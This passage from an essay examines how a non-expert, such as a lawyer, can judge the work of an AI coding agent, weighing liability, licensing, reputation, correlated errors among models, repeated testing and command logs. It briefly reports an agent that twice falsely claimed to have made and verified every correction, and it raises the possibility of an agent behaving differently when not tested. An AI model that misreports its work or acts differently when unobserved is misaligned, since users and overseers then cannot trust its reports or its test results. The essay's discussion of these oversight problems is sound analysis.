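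The company may also refuse responsibility, as Lovable did by pointing out that customers had agreed to protect their own data. Baum and colleagues hold that the person directing the agent is morally answerable for what it does, even when not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. Nobody would hold a patient answerable for a surgeon's mistake on these grounds. The argument is persuasive when applied to the head of a research group whose agent answers her letters, but less so when applied to a lawyer who has never heard of access rules.

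Licensing is harder to apply to AI agents. A medical exam covers a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, but a person who knows the sample usually knows much of the rest. Examiners can't assume this about an agent, which may build a flawless calendar and forget the access rules. They would also have to repeat the exam whenever the company changed the model.

### Reputation and second opinions

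Reputation has an advantage with agents because many people may use the same model, so their experiences add up much faster than those of one surgeon's patients. But customers can report only what they notice, so thousands of good reviews of the booking calendars an agent builds are very weak evidence that it stores passwords safely.

In Erlei and Meub's simulations, the effect of reputation depended on the sellers' instructions. When sellers had no stated objective, letting buyers recognise them raised the group's total earnings from $234 to $322. When sellers were told to maximise their own earnings, letting buyers recognise them lowered the total from about $244 to $155. The AI buyers looked mainly at prices and kept returning to sellers that had cheated them. People may do better, at least when they can tell they have been cheated. Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings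 improved outcomes for consumers, while the chance to diagnose the problem themselves did not.

Second opinions discourage cheating because a seller who recommends unnecessary work may lose the customer to a more honest one. With human experts, the buyer has to pay for two diagnoses. A second AI opinion costs very little, whether it is a simple answer, a critique or a debate, but it may not add much to the first.

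Goldman's worry about counting experts explains why. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the site is safe, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time approves it. The chance rises to 80%. If a second, equally good reviewer independently agrees, it rises to

(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

If the second reviewer repeats whatever the first one concluded, the chance that the first is right stays at 80%, and a hundred more reviewers who do the same won't change it. Agreement also adds nothing if the second reviewer agrees 40% of the time whether the first is right or wrong. It raises the chance only if the second reviewer is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

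In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The calculation above holds for the cases it describes, but people who share a source don't always follow that source so blindly.

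Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another, at least about double the baseline rates. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so choosing two of the best models doesn't prevent shared mistakes.

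*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a vote among models would help. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a layperson would have had no way to tell which one.

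*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found signs that models from different companies make the same confident mistakes, though it compared them on only 46 questions. It warns that agreement between companies' models is not itself evidence of correctness. Taken literally, this is too strong, since the majority in the Colombian test was usually right. But the lawyer should treat agreement among three models as much weaker evidence than three independent opinions. Human experts also share textbooks and teachers, so the difference is one of degree, but a human specialist's second opinion would probably be more independent than another model's.

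### Conversation as a test of understanding

A manager can ask an employee whether they see why something matters and correct a misunderstanding on the spot. Baum and colleagues argue that this isn't reliable with an agent, because nothing guarantees that the conversation will change how it behaves.

An agent may give an excellent answer to the manager's question, but that answer seems to be weaker evidence of what it will do later than a person's would be, though people bluff too. The agent that built the school-trips app twice reported, wrongly, that it had made and verified every correction. The lawyer would learn more by asking what the site will do when a client tries to open someone else's booking, and then trying it.

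### Repeated tests and complete records

Agents also offer safeguards that human experts can't. A hospital that wants to know how often a surgeon misses a rare complication has to wait for patients who have it. A company can have an agent build the same booking site 300 times, starting afresh each time. If the site's access rules are right every time, the agent's failure rate on that task is probably below 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting all 300 right.

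The lawyer couldn't judge 300 sets of access rules, but a specialist could write an automatic test once, and every novice could use the results. Those results are better evidence than a surgeon's reputation, at least for that version of the agent and that kind of site. They help much less with an unusual request that nobody has tested, and relying on them assumes that the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

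Software can also log every command an agent runs and every file it changes, without relying on the agent's own account. A surgeon's notes, by contrast, contain only what the surgeon chose to write down. A novice may not understand most of an agent's log, but can keep it and pay a specialist to read the parts that matter. If someone later steals the clients' data, the specialist may be able to find the change that removed the access rule and tell whether the lawyer had asked for it.
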